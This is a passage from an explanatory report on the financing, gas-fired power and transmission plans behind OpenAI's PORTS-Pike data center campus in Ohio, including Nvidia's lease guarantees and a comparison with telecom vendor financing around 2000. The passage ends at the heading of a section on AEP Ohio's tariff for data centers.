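The other part of the defense is that people and companies really do want AI computing. Nvidia's data center revenue in the October quarter included $60.1 billion from hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, most of which are very profitable. The other $47.5 billion came from AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, estimates that the major AI developers will provide about 15 percent of data center revenue in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

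That 15 percent may understate Nvidia's dependence on companies like OpenAI. Cloud companies buy chips partly to rent them to AI developers, and it is unclear whether Kress's estimate includes those chips.

Kress also cited venture capital as evidence of demand. AI companies raised more than $400 billion in the first half of 2026 and spend about 70 percent of such funding on computing, according to *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business* (Estrada, 2026). These figures also support the critics, because they imply that about $280 billion of computing budgets came from investors rather than users. Demand could therefore fall if investors lost confidence, even if no user left.

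The defense shows that Nvidia is not funding most of today's demand with its own money, but not that demand will last into the 2030s, when OpenAI must pay for the whole campus.

### Telecom equipment makers around 2000

In the late 1990s, new telephone and internet companies borrowed heavily, often from their equipment suppliers, to build networks. By September 2000, Lucent, the largest American equipment maker, had promised its customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees. Nortel and Cisco had each committed a few billion dollars.

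One of Lucent's customers was Winstar, which sold wireless internet connections to businesses. Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend Winstar up to $2 billion, mostly to buy Lucent's equipment. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, owing Lucent about $700 million. A bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it didn't yet need, so that Lucent could report higher sales.

Lucent set aside more than $2 billion for bad debts and customer loans in its 2001 fiscal year. The drop in orders hurt it far more. Its annual revenue fell from about $34 billion in 2000 to about $12 billion in 2002, and its shares fell from more than $80 to less than $1. Cisco survived, but it wrote off about $2.2 billion of equipment and parts it had ordered for customers who no longer wanted them. Nvidia, too, could lose more from lost sales and its $390 billion of supply commitments than from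 the guarantees.

| | Lucent, 2000 | Nvidia, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for customers | $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees | $118 billion in guarantees |
| Compared with annual revenue | 24% | 25% |
| Time to earn that much profit | Almost 7 years | 5 to 6 months |

The Nvidia column uses the company's October-quarter revenue and profit, projected over a full year. The two companies' support was about the same size relative to their sales, but Nvidia is far more profitable and could absorb a much larger loss.

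The comparison fails in other ways too. Lucent lent customers money to buy its own equipment, which was worth little once they failed, whereas Nvidia's guarantee covers buildings that another company might lease. Most of the fiber-optic cable that telecom companies laid during the boom was still unused in 2001, while in 2026 AI chips were scarce and even old ones rented at high prices.

Nvidia's position is worse than Lucent's in two respects. Almost 90 percent of Nvidia's guarantees depend on OpenAI, while Lucent spread its support over many customers. The Ohio leases also run for 20 years, compared with several years for a typical Lucent loan.

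### How Nvidia's guarantees grew

Nvidia began guaranteeing customers' leases in the fall of 2025.

| Date | Maximum Nvidia could owe |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | $0.86 billion |
| April 2026 | $3.5 billion |
| August 2026 | $108.5 billion |
| October 2026 | $118 billion |

Nvidia's first guarantee covered one partner's lease for five years. The partner gave Nvidia warrants in return and put $470 million in escrow, more than half of what Nvidia could owe. The partner had already agreed to sell the data center's computing capacity. Nvidia's later guarantees have had much less escrow backing.

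Six days before the Ohio deal, Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley told clients that Nvidia's direct credit exposure was mostly to a couple of small cloud companies, according to State of AI. He was right at the time, when the total was $3.5 billion, but the exposure has since grown.

Nvidia has continued to add guarantees since August, raising the total by $9.5 billion in the October quarter, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The Ohio project still accounts for $105 billion, so guarantees for other projects almost quadrupled, to about $13 billion. Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes.

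That $13 billion is separate from Meta's guarantee of about the same size in El Paso, Texas. *Nvidia Guaranteed Up to $105B on OpenAI's Ohio Lease* (Smalera, 2026) mentions both the Ohio and El Paso guarantees but doesn't name Meta as the El Paso guarantor. In July, Meta (2026) announced the 1-gigawatt El Paso campus, which it will own jointly with funds managed by BlackRock and lease for its own use. Meta can leave after four years, so it promised to cover part of any loss in the buildings' value. Its guarantee is not circular financing, because Meta is the tenant and doesn't sell the chips.

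Besides its guarantees, Nvidia supports customers by agreeing to rent computing from them. In July it had $36 billion of these agreements with AI cloud companies that buy its chips. They are closer to circular financing than the Ohio deal is, because Nvidia has promised to buy from its own customers. Its commitment shrinks as the cloud companies find other users. The $36 billion excludes the $20 billion of data center leases that Nvidia expects to reassign.

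The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares Nvidia to a central bank for its customers, although Nvidia cannot create money to cover its losses. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialize in AI computing. OpenAI is not one, but the $170 billion probably includes the Ohio guarantee, because the guarantees and other commitments that Nvidia disclosed in August total $164.5 billion.

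It is unclear whether Nvidia will now become more cautious. In October it was in talks to support Firmus, the Australian cloud company that had just abandoned its share sale (Dina, *Huang*, 2026). In November, after Huang resigned, Kress told analysts that Nvidia was looking closely at which companies to help. She had reportedly pushed to reduce the Ohio guarantee from $250 billion (Technopolis News, *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply*, 2026).

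### Risk to the wider financial system

Analysts disagree about how much deals among AI companies should worry investors. Danni Hewson of the investment platform AJ Bell told Rooprai and Bautzer that investors were right to worry about a "never-ending loop of AI deals," but that some circularity was inevitable with so few large companies in the field. Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives told Estrada that Nvidia's August results had eased some concerns about financing, though he expected debt to remain an issue.

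Smalera raises a different concern, that OpenAI's valuation may partly reflect its suppliers' support rather than its business. Investors who see the Ohio campus as proof of OpenAI's strength may be relying on Nvidia's credit without realizing it.

Financial authorities have mostly addressed AI debt in general rather than this deal. In its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England warned that AI companies' growing links with credit markets and with one another could lead to losses for lenders if share prices fall.

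U.S. regulators have made such lending easier. Since the 2008 financial crisis, companies that bundle loans into securities have generally had to keep at least 5 percent of the risk, which gives them a reason to avoid bad loans. In July 2026, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that this rule does not apply to certain data center debt, according to Hong. Larry Fink, the head of BlackRock, has compared the new financing to the creation of mortgage-backed securities, Smalera reports. Fink may have meant the comparison favorably, since BlackRock is one of the six firms raising money for Nvidia's $500 billion plan. But mortgage-backed securities also spread losses from bad home loans throughout the financial system in 2008.

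The Ohio guarantee is unlikely to cause a financial crisis by itself, because Nvidia could pay the full amount from a few months' profit. A fall in Nvidia's share price could do more harm. At its August price of about $225, the company was worth $5.4 trillion, so a 20 percent fall would cost shareholders about $1.1 trillion, ten times the guarantee. The greater danger to lenders is that many AI projects fail together, including those with no strong guarantor.

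### How to tell healthy demand from inflated demand

The best evidence of healthy demand would be what OpenAI's customers pay. Chips, rent and electricity for a full first phase would cost roughly $43 billion to $53 billion a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue from all its computing was about $50 billion in November. It would need to roughly double its revenue to cover the first phase on top of its existing costs, and it was already losing money. If customers provide that revenue, demand is healthy regardless of how the companies financed the buildings.

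If rents for older chips fell sharply while Nvidia's sales kept rising, customers across the industry would probably be buying more chips than they could use. In 2026, these rents were high.

Slow payment can be another warning sign, because a supplier can raise its sales by giving weak customers more time to pay. Customers owed Nvidia $63 billion in July, 64 percent more than in January, while its quarterly revenue rose about 41 percent. This is weak evidence of a problem, because Nvidia gives some financially strong customers longer to pay for large projects.

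The second phase at PORTS-Pike will be a more direct test. If lenders finance those eight buildings on OpenAI's credit alone, they will have judged that revenue from OpenAI's customers can cover the rent. If they require another Nvidia guarantee, the critics' first premise will still hold several years after the first deal.

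## The gas plants planned to power the campus

Existing power lines can supply only the first 800 megawatts at PORTS-Pike. The rest of the campus depends on gas plants that had no financing, no pipeline and no state approval in early December 2026. The plan is for Japan to fund 9.2 gigawatts of gas plants at a cost of about $33 billion. The first plant could open around the end of 2028, which would give the campus enough power for about four of its 17 buildings. The second probably can't open fully before 2031, although Nvidia expects nine buildings to be in service by 2030.

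### Who would pay for the plants and own them

The funding comes from a July 2025 trade deal in which Japan agreed to pay $550 billion for projects in the United States that the Trump administration selects. In return, Japan received concessions, including a cut in the tariff on its goods from 24 to 15 percent, according to Gearino's *A massive, Trump-backed power plant may be too big to succeed*.

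SB Energy's prospectus, as Cape Fear Advisors describes it, and Nvidia's guarantee contract each cover part of the arrangement. Together they describe this chain:

1. Japan provides the money, at least partly through the Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC), a state-owned bank.
2. A company owned jointly by the US Department of Commerce and a JBIC entity owns the plants.
3. An affiliate of SoftBank develops and operates them.
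4. An affiliate of SB Energy buys electricity for the buildings, and OpenAI pays for it.

The two countries would split any profit equally until Japan had earned an agreed amount. After that, 90 percent would go to the United States. If the plants made a profit of $1 billion in a year, Japan would receive $500 million before reaching that amount and $100 million afterward. Japan is essentially making a loan rather than buying a stake, according to an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that Gearino cites.

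SB Energy told investors that "no binding or non-binding agreement has been executed" between it and any government body on funding, building, owning or operating the gas plants. It expects the money to come from commitments that are "subject to political and budgetary processes."

Public officials have sounded more certain. In May, a Department of Energy spokesperson told Gearino that the administration already had the first portion of the Japanese funding. By May 29, JBIC had decided to fund a gas project in Ohio, according to its *Interim Environmental Examination Report* (2026). But on November 19, SB Energy still described the plants as "not yet financed or constructed."

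These statements can all be true. Japan may have approved money for the program even if no one has signed the financing for these plants. SoftBank's affiliate may have agreements with the Commerce Department that SB Energy has not signed. But SB Energy has promised OpenAI buildings with power, and it has no contract to enforce against either government if the plants are late or never open.

The September prospectus also described the plants as not yet "contracted", but the November amendment dropped that word. Someone presumably signed a contract in between, but SB Energy did not explain the change.

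SB Energy's separation from the gas plants depends partly on how the company describes them. Its head of development presented the first plant to residents at an open house in late July. A month later, the company told investors that "an affiliate of SoftBank that is not our subsidiary" was developing the plants, according to Latitude Media (2026). The prospectus also mentions spending on early development of large gas plants for the company's data centers but does not link that spending to Ohio.

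The trade deal could change. Canary Media warned in March that court rulings against the tariffs might lead SoftBank and SB Energy to back out, because Japan would no longer need to invest in exchange for tariff relief. Gregory Auclair of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Gearino that Japan has other reasons to keep its promise, including its security relationship with the United States.

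Timing is also a problem, because Japan's payments are due by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029, but most of the construction will probably come later. Japan would have to pay for much of the work in advance, or the next administration would have to continue the arrangement. Auclair said "all bets are off" once a new administration takes over.

### The three plants

Portsmouth Gas DevCo, LLC is the applicant for the gas plants before the Ohio Power Siting Board, which approves large power plants and transmission lines in the state. An official told New Project Media that the board has authority even over the federal part of the site (*Details emerge on CPV, SB Energy plants in Ohio*).

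| Plant | Capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.77 GW | Application under review |
| Second | 5 GW | At the pre-application stage on November 16 |
| Third | About 3.5 GW | Known only from a filing by PJM |
| Total | About 10.3 GW | |

PJM runs the electricity grid and wholesale power market in Ohio and all or part of a dozen other states.

The total is about 1.1 gigawatts more than the 9.2 in the trade deal, most likely because the three plants include capacity from outside the deal. At the July open house, a company official said that 9.2 gigawatts came from the deal and that SB Energy would arrange another 0.8, according to Inside Climate News' *The Coming Out Party for the Country’s Largest Gas Power Plant*. That makes 10 gigawatts, and rounding could account for most of the rest.

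The official may instead have meant the 800 megawatts that the campus will draw from existing lines. In that case, the filings include a gigawatt of extra gas capacity, which could serve as a reserve while other turbines are under repair. SB Energy's prospectus gives only the 9.2-gigawatt figure and does not explain how Gas DevCo fits into the program.

The siting board's staff investigates each application and recommends approval, rejection or approval with conditions. Its report on the first plant was due on Saturday, December 5, and the recommendation was not yet known. Hearings follow on December 10 and January 6. In Ohio siting cases, residents usually speak at the first hearing and lawyers question witnesses at the second. The board's members then vote, and they do not have to follow the staff's recommendation.

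Recent decisions suggest that the board will approve the plant. On November 19, it approved two gas plants for data centers elsewhere in the state, according to Pickerington Online's *OPSB Approves Natural Gas Power Plant in Millersport* (2026). One will serve a data center in Ashville, where residents had voted 1,469 to 331 against the village's deal with the developer 16 days before the approval. The two approvals raised the on-site gas capacity that Ohio has permitted for data centers from 1.3 to 3.5 gigawatts, according to Thomas's *Ohio Regulators Just Approved a Data Center Gas Plant* (2026).

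Those cases are an imperfect guide because neither plant will connect to the grid and both are smaller than the first Pike County plant. The board's final vote will also probably come after Ohio's new governor takes office in January, and governors appoint most of the board's voting members.

### Turbines and SoftBank's $3.7 billion charge

A gas turbine burns gas to spin a generator. A simple-cycle plant releases the hot exhaust, while a combined-cycle plant uses it to boil water for a steam turbine and so generates about 50% more electricity from the same fuel.

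SB Energy's posters at the open house listed three types of turbine:

- The LM2500 is small, similar to a jet engine, and can change its output quickly.
- The 6F is larger and more efficient.
- The 7HA.02 is the largest and most efficient, and will form part of a combined-cycle system.

GE Vernova will supply all 77 turbines, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *SoftBank Ohio Gas Plants Get Express Lane Around PJM's Clogged Queue* (2026). If these 77 turbines cover all three plants, they average about 133 megawatts each. A 7HA.02 produces more than 350 megawatts, so most of the turbines must be the smaller types.

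Turbines are scarce, and some developers wait years for them. SoftBank therefore reserved equipment early, including some it later decided it did not want. On November 10, it reported a loss of $3.73 billion on power equipment for its US data center projects, including PORTS-Pike. The loss included about $2.85 billion in advance payments it can't get back and $880 million for changing or settling contracts, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026).

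Yoshimitsu Goto, SoftBank's finance chief, said the company had rushed to secure some equipment while it was in short supply, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026). SoftBank said the plan changed because requirements at its projects were evolving.

The Ohio project may still have its turbines despite the charge. SoftBank had paid $9.48 billion toward equipment by the end of September. If the lost advances were part of that sum, about $6.6 billion in payments toward other orders remains. SB Energy also claimed in its November amendment to have "access to turbine reservations that meet our project timelines."

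One possible explanation is that SoftBank dropped a second supplier, though it has not confirmed this. In May, an SB Energy spokesperson said the turbines would come from "multiple sources including GE Vernova," but the October list contains only GE Vernova. SoftBank may recover up to $2.1 billion in rebates over ten years, but only if it buys more equipment.

The larger worry is that a changed order could delay the later plants. Turbines for a 2028 opening must already have a place in the factory's schedule, but those for the 5-gigawatt plant could still move back in the queue if SoftBank changed its plans again. SoftBank has not published delivery dates.

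### The missing pipeline

The plants also need gas. Salley (2026), in *Beyond the PORTS Fence*, found a proposal for a 33-mile gas pipeline in the records of the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency (Ohio EPA). But nobody had applied for permission to build it by November 12, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

Ohio produces a lot of gas, and Canary Media did not expect supply to be an obstacle for at least the first ten years. Getting the gas to the plants is harder. Timothy Fox of the research firm ClearView Energy Partners told Gearino that the developers need both a pipeline, which takes time to build, and contracts with gas producers.

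Kinder Morgan, one of the largest US pipeline companies, is among 21 companies that told SoftBank they intend to take part in the wider project, according to SoftBank Group's *Launch of the “Portsmouth Consortium”* (2026). The others include the builders Bechtel and Kiewit and several Japanese banks. Kinder Morgan's expression of interest does not oblige it to build anything.

### Air permits and the environmental review

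Under the Clean Air Act, a developer generally needs a permit before it starts building a plant of this size. The permit limits how much pollution the plant may release and requires equipment to reduce it. The Ohio EPA issues these permits.

Salley reviewed the agency's records from September and October. The records include a gas plant of up to 1.77 gigawatts, but they do not show that every proposed facility had final approval.

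JBIC, Japan's state bank, decided to fund the project before the environmental work was ready, on the condition that it would carry out its environmental review afterward. It placed the project in Category A, its class for projects with potentially serious effects, because the site includes or lies near sensitive areas.

According to a form attached to its report, apparently from February, a full review was impossible because the developers had not chosen the exact location of the turbines and had no permit applications ready. When asked how much groundwater they would pump and how much land they would clear, they answered "undecided." JBIC nevertheless expected no significant harm to critical habitats, though it could hardly have tested that conclusion without a final site. By the July open house, the developers had settled on about 770 acres just south of the old enrichment plant.

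The Trump administration is also hurrying the federal environmental review of the campus, according to a Heatmap News report summarized in Raw Story's *Trump alarms red state with power plant bombshell* (2026). A fast review may help the developers stay on schedule, but it also gives opponents more to challenge in court.

### When each plant could open

The developers want the first gas plant running by the end of 2028. The table compares the plants' likely opening dates with when the buildings will need the power. It assumes that SB Energy completes the buildings at a steady pace and that each needs 590 megawatts in total, based on the campus's planned ratio of generation to computing.

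| Supply | Running total | Buildings it could power | Needed from | Likely ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing lines | 0.8 GW | 1 | 2028 | 2028 |
| First gas plant | 2.6 GW | 4 | Late 2028 | Late 2028 to 2029 |
| Second gas plant | 7.6 GW | 12 | Mid-2029 | 2031 |
| Third gas plant | 11.1 GW | 17 | 2031 | 2032 or later |

The pipeline is the missing item most likely to delay the first plant. The siting case is well advanced, and SoftBank has already paid for equipment. Engineers would need gas by about mid-2028 to test the turbines. If laying 33 miles of pipe takes nine months and approval takes another nine, the developers must apply by the first few months of 2027. Disputes with landowners could use up the little time they have to spare.

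Although a lack of funding could do more damage than a lack of gas, since contractors will not start without money, it may be easier to fix. SoftBank could lend its affiliate enough to begin work on the first plant while the governments finish their agreements, but more money would not let the plant run without gas.

The second plant faces a delay much sooner because it needs a full application to the siting board. For a smaller project elsewhere in Ohio, a 1.45-gigawatt combined-cycle plant, Competitive Power Ventures expected to apply in July 2026, start building in the second quarter of 2028 and finish in the fourth quarter of 2031, according to New Project Media. If the 5-gigawatt plant were approved in late 2027 and also took about three and a half years to build, it would open in mid-2031.

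Five of the nine buildings that Nvidia guarantees could therefore be finished up to two years before they have power. That would probably delay their rent and could let OpenAI leave.

The developers could narrow the gap by running the large gas turbines before finishing the steam equipment, which would supply about two-thirds of the plant's output sooner. They could also buy more electricity from the grid, but Latitude Media doubts that PJM could supply the full campus, because its market is already short of capacity.

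The third plant had no siting case in mid-November. It has the most time because the buildings that need it open last, but it is also the easiest to cancel if OpenAI's growth stays slow.

The gas plants can skip PJM's queue for grid connections, a common source of delay, under an agreement that PJM filed with federal regulators on October 13, according to Marcellus Drilling News. Susan Tierney of the consulting firm Analysis Group had told Gearino in the spring that PJM's approval could take years. PJM still has to study how the plants would affect the grid.

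SB Energy's forecasts have been optimistic so far. In the spring, its co-chief executive said the company would "go vertical on the first data center this summer," but the site still had no foundations in early November. Tierney found it hard to imagine the whole gas project finished by January 2029, and the state of the filings supports that view for everything after the first plant.

### Gas use and carbon dioxide

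The first plant could emit more than 9 million US short tons (about 8.2 million metric tons) of greenhouse gases a year, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026). The figure is probably based on the plant running at full power all year, as estimates in permit applications usually are.

At full power, the first plant would produce 15.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year and emit about 0.53 kilograms of greenhouse gases per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 0.33 kilograms for an efficient combined-cycle plant. The first plant will therefore probably use mostly the smaller, less efficient turbines, which are faster to install but burn about 60 percent more gas for the same electricity.

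The table gives a rough estimate of emissions from the full 9.2 gigawatts, based on published figures. It uses the reported emissions for the first plant and Fox's rate of gas use for the other 7.43 gigawatts. Fox calculated that a 9.2-gigawatt plant running 90 percent of the time would use 1.2 billion cubic feet of gas a day, a figure that implies efficient turbines throughout. Burning a thousand cubic feet of gas releases about 55 kilograms of carbon dioxide.

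| | Full output | 90 percent | 65 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity per year (billion kWh) | 81 | 73 | 52 |
| Gas per year (billion cubic feet) | 540 | 490 | 350 |
| Compared with Ohio's gas production | 25% | 23% | 16% |
| Carbon dioxide per year (million metric tons) | 30 | 27 | 19 |
| Compared with Ohio's energy-related emissions | 16% | 14% | 10% |

The plants can't run at full output all year, because turbines need maintenance. At 90 percent of full output, they would supply an average of 8.3 gigawatts, enough to run every computer on the campus constantly if cooling and losses added very little. The 65 percent figure comes from an estimate in Insurance Journal (2026) that the project would become one of the country's largest sources of carbon dioxide from electricity. A realistic load for a finished campus lies between the two, because data centers run day and night but rarely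 draw their maximum power.

Ohio produced 5.9 billion cubic feet of gas a day in 2024, or about 2.15 trillion over the year, and it uses roughly 1.3 trillion a year. The plants would raise that consumption by between a quarter and two-fifths. Ohio's energy-related carbon dioxide emissions were roughly 190 million metric tons a year in the early 2020s, about a third of which came from power plants. The new plants would raise power-plant emissions by between 30 and 50 percent.

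If the developers built all 10.3 gigawatts in the filings, emissions at full output would be about 33 million metric tons. More small turbines would raise the total. The estimates also leave out methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from wells and pipelines before the gas reaches a power plant.

Other pollutants would affect people living nearby more. The first plant alone could release nearly 2,400 tons a year of pollutants that form smog and soot, according to Oil & Gas Watch. It reports that Pike County has the ninth-highest cancer rate of Ohio's 88 counties and that 54 percent of people within three miles of the site have low incomes. The cancer rate does not show what caused the cancers, but it makes more pollution harder for some residents to accept. Gina Doyle, who lives about three miles away and has campaigned for years over cancer risk from the uranium plant, told Inside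 Climate News that she opposes the project and that almost nobody else in the community does so publicly.

### The developers' case and the objections

The developers argue mainly that a new data center should come with its own power supply. Without new plants, the campus would compete with homes and businesses for a limited supply of electricity. In its request for federal help, SB Energy wrote that it would build new gas generation to "balance data center power demand." Gas plants can run at any hour, and Ohio has plenty of gas.

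Energy Secretary Chris Wright promised in March that the project would not raise customers' electricity or gas bills. The Department of Energy called the campus "shovel-ready" in the spring, although no one had yet applied to build the first gas plant or its pipeline. In October, an assistant energy secretary was in Cincinnati, still promoting the investment, according to Steffen (2026), in *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*.

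Critics first object to the price. The plants would cost about $3,590 per kilowatt, two to three times what a combined-cycle plant cost two years earlier, according to Ric O'Connell of GridLab, a nonprofit that advises on the electricity grid. O'Connell told Gearino that "the whole thing doesn't add up" and predicted that the power plant would be scaled back or canceled once Trump left office.

By a rough calculation, that price means OpenAI would pay at least 6.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, rather than the 5 cents assumed earlier for its electricity bill. Repaying $33 billion over 20 years at 7 percent interest would cost $3.1 billion a year, or 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour if the plants ran at 90 percent of capacity. Gas at an illustrative $3 per million British thermal units would add about 2 cents. At 65 percent of capacity, the total would be about 8 cents.

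At 90 percent of capacity, the higher price would add about $1 billion a year to OpenAI's costs, which is small compared with rent and chips. O'Connell is probably right that the electricity will be expensive, but the price alone would not stop a tenant that expects to earn far more from its computers. The high price would matter much more to the plants' owner if OpenAI left, because other buyers could get cheaper power elsewhere.

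Mike Hogan of the Regulatory Assistance Project, another nonprofit, disputes the promise to protect consumers. Data center companies can pay for their own plants and lines, but they buy gas and turbines in the same markets as everyone else. Hogan expects rising demand from this and other projects to increase heating and electricity bills substantially. Ohio produces a lot of gas, which may reduce the effect locally, but exports and other new plants also draw on that supply.

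In February, some rival power companies feared that a huge project with the president's support would draw capital away from their own, according to Bloomberg's *Trump-Backed Gas Project Has Competitors Rattled Over Risks* (2026). If they canceled plants and the Pike County plants were then delayed, the region could end up with less electricity than it would have had without the project.

Hogan also compares the plan to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when US companies built far more gas plants than the country turned out to need. AI data centers may become more efficient before the later plants open. Building in stages reduces the risk of overbuilding, because the owners can stop after the first or second plant. But the plants last for decades, and OpenAI's leases end around 2050.

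### Batteries, solar and nuclear power

Almost all the planned generation is gas, even though SB Energy's existing business is solar power and batteries. O'Connell argues that electricity would be cheaper from wind, solar and batteries, or from existing gas, coal and nuclear plants.

Solar power could replace some of the gas but is unlikely to replace all of it. Panels in Ohio produce about a fifth of their maximum output on average, so supplying 8 gigawatts around the clock would take about 40 gigawatts of panels, along with enormous batteries. The panels would cover roughly 280,000 acres, about the area of Pike County. They could be built outside the county, but SB Energy would then need more transmission lines.

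Batteries are a more practical addition because they can absorb sudden changes in a data center's demand and keep it running while a turbine starts. The Fairfield Energy Center, one of the two plants that the siting board approved in November, will combine 1,350 megawatts of gas generation with 1,040 megawatts of battery storage. A similar system in Pike County could reduce the need for spare turbines, but it would not replace the gas supply.

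In January 2026, Meta and the reactor company Oklo announced plans for a 1.2-gigawatt nuclear campus in the county to support Meta's data centers. The first reactor is due around 2030 at the earliest. Even if all of that power went to PORTS-Pike instead, it would run only two of the 17 buildings.

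## The transmission lines and who pays for them

PORTS-Pike needs $4.2 billion of new high-voltage lines and substations, and SB Energy has promised to pay for them. If it does, other customers should pay little or nothing for them. But the campus could also raise the prices of energy, gas, and keeping enough power plants available, and the promise doesn't cover those increases. If SB Energy stopped paying for the lines and substations, other customers in Ohio would probably have to pay instead.

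### What the enrichment plant left behind

In 1952, a group of utilities that included AEP founded the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation to power the new enrichment plant. The company built two coal plants on the Ohio River, with a combined capacity of almost 2.4 gigawatts, and high-voltage lines to Pike County. The lines remained after the government ended its power contract in 2003.

This spare capacity is why OpenAI expects its first 800 megawatts in 2028, before the new lines are ready. AEP Ohio (2026) said power would begin flowing to the site in 2029, presumably meaning power from the new lines.

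### The new line and the rest of the $4.2 billion

The main new line will run at 765 kilovolts (kV), the highest voltage in use on the US grid. A higher voltage lets a line carry the same power with less current, so the wires lose less energy as heat. To carry the same power, a 765-kV line needs 45 percent of the current that a 345-kV line does, and it loses about a fifth as much energy if the wires have the same resistance. AEP Ohio says a 765-kV line can carry six times as much power as a 345-kV line. Over a short distance, a 765-kV line could carry 4 to 6 gigawatts.

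The Baku-Gavin line is about 51 miles long (Salley, 2026, *Hearing set Oct. 27 in Jackson on 51-mile Baku-Gavin line*). Gavin is a large coal plant on the Ohio River, east of Pike County, with an existing 765-kV substation. Baku is apparently the new substation at the campus end.

This line can account for only a small part of the budget. Planners typically estimate $5 million to $8 million a mile for a 765-kV line, or $250 million to $400 million for 51 miles, so most of the $4.2 billion must be for substations, transformers and other lines. By comparison, all the Ohio projects in the 2025 regional plan total about $3.9 billion, according to PJM's *2025 Ohio State Infrastructure Report* (2026).

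A campus with its own gas plants still needs strong transmission lines. The whole project, which PJM calls "Flagship," includes roughly 10 gigawatts of demand and 10.2 gigawatts of gas generation, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*. The grid would have to make up the difference at once if a large turbine failed, and the lines would have to carry away the unneeded power if the computers suddenly stopped.

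### The approvals

The line needs approval from the Ohio Power Siting Board, and PJM has to work out how the whole project would affect the grid. PJM started late because it did not know about the project until the Trump administration announced it, as a PJM spokesperson confirmed in a report quoted by Energy Central.

- June 15: The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO), the state's utility regulator, asked PJM to plan the lines under a rarely used procedure called the State Agreement Approach (Marcellus Drilling News' *Ohio Uses NJ Wind Tool to Fast-Track Piketon Gas/AI Power Lines* (2026)).
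- September 8: PJM presented the request to its transmission advisory committee, according to PJM's *Agenda* (2026).
- October 13: PJM filed a signed study agreement with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission rates.
- October 27: The siting board scheduled a public hearing on Baku-Gavin in Jackson, between the campus and the Gavin plant.
- November 3: A settlement in the siting case set conditions for the line, including PJM's study, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

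In Ohio siting cases, a settlement usually records what the applicant, the board's staff and some other parties agreed to. It doesn't bind the board's members, who still have to vote. Because of the condition, the siting case alone can't settle the matter. If PJM found that the grid needed more work, the $4.2 billion estimate from March could rise, and SB Energy and AEP would have to agree on who would pay the extra.

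### How PJM normally shares transmission costs

Under the usual rules, the cost of a new line reaches household bills in four steps:

1. PJM or the local utility decides that the grid needs the line.
2. PJM assigns the cost to one or more zones, which are roughly utilities' territories. For a regional line of 500 kV or more, it generally divides half the cost among all zones by peak demand and the other half by how much each zone uses the line. The cost of a local project stays in the utility's own zone.
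3. The line's owner calculates a yearly charge to cover its profit, taxes, maintenance and the gradual repayment of its investment. FERC oversees the formula.
4. The local utility passes its share to customers. AEP Ohio does this through a transmission fee. The Ohio Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the service plan that contains the fee (Court News Ohio's *Court Rejects Challenge to AEP Ohio Electric Service Plan*).

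Under these rules, households can end up paying for lines that data centers need. AEP and FirstEnergy, another utility, are partners in a $1.1 billion Ohio project driven by data centers. The Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, says Ohio ratepayers will cover about 60 percent of the cost, or $660 million (Yahoo Finance, *AMP, ratepayer advocates oppose ROE, rates proposed for $1.1B AEP-FirstEnergy transmission project*).

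In June 2026, FERC ordered PJM to defend its transmission rules, aiming to keep households from paying for data centers' needs. Maryland's consumer advocate objects that the order leaves in place rules that guarantee households will pay for them (Office of People's Counsel's *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify 'show cause' order*).

Local projects also get less scrutiny. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel complained to FERC about this three years ago. It argues that the state's utilities have since planned more than $4.3 billion of local lines without adequate oversight (Howland, 2026, *Ohio ratepayer advocate urges FERC to resolve 3-year-old local transmission complaint*).

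### How the Ohio deal differs

Two arrangements replace the usual cost sharing for the PORTS-Pike transmission lines. SB Energy has committed to pay for the lines, and the PUCO has asked PJM to use the State Agreement Approach. This procedure lets a state add a project to the regional plan "as long as the state agrees to assume the cost," according to PJM's *The State Agreement Approach* (2025).

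The procedure protects customers in PJM's other states but does not by itself protect Ohioans. If Ohio sponsors the lines, its customers owe nothing as long as SB Energy pays. If SB Energy doesn't pay, they would probably bear the whole cost, which the usual rules for a regional line would have spread as far as New Jersey. The study agreement does not necessarily commit Ohio to sponsoring the lines, because the state could still decline after seeing the results.

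New Jersey, the first state to use the procedure, has already run into this problem. In 2022 it chose about $1.1 billion of grid work for planned offshore wind farms. Developers then canceled several of the wind farms, and the state has delayed part of the work.

SB Energy's promise is therefore the main protection for Ohio's customers, and how well it protects them depends on when the company pays. If SB Energy paid AEP before construction, AEP would have no investment to recover from anyone else. But SB Energy is short of cash and might instead repay AEP over many years, which would leave AEP with billions of dollars at risk.

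AEP has a financial reason to prefer installments, because a utility normally earns a profit on its own investment but not on equipment that a customer has already paid for. AEP enlarged its investment plan in October (AEP, 2026), by 30 percent according to *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026). The increase does not show whether the plan includes the Pike County lines. In March, AEP Ohio left the method of payment to later regulatory filings.

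SB Energy's *Portsmouth Data Center*, a request for federal help with permits, describes grid upgrades that will "benefit not just the project but also the overall grid." This may well be true, but it is also the usual argument for making other customers share the cost.

### AEP Ohio's tariff for data centers

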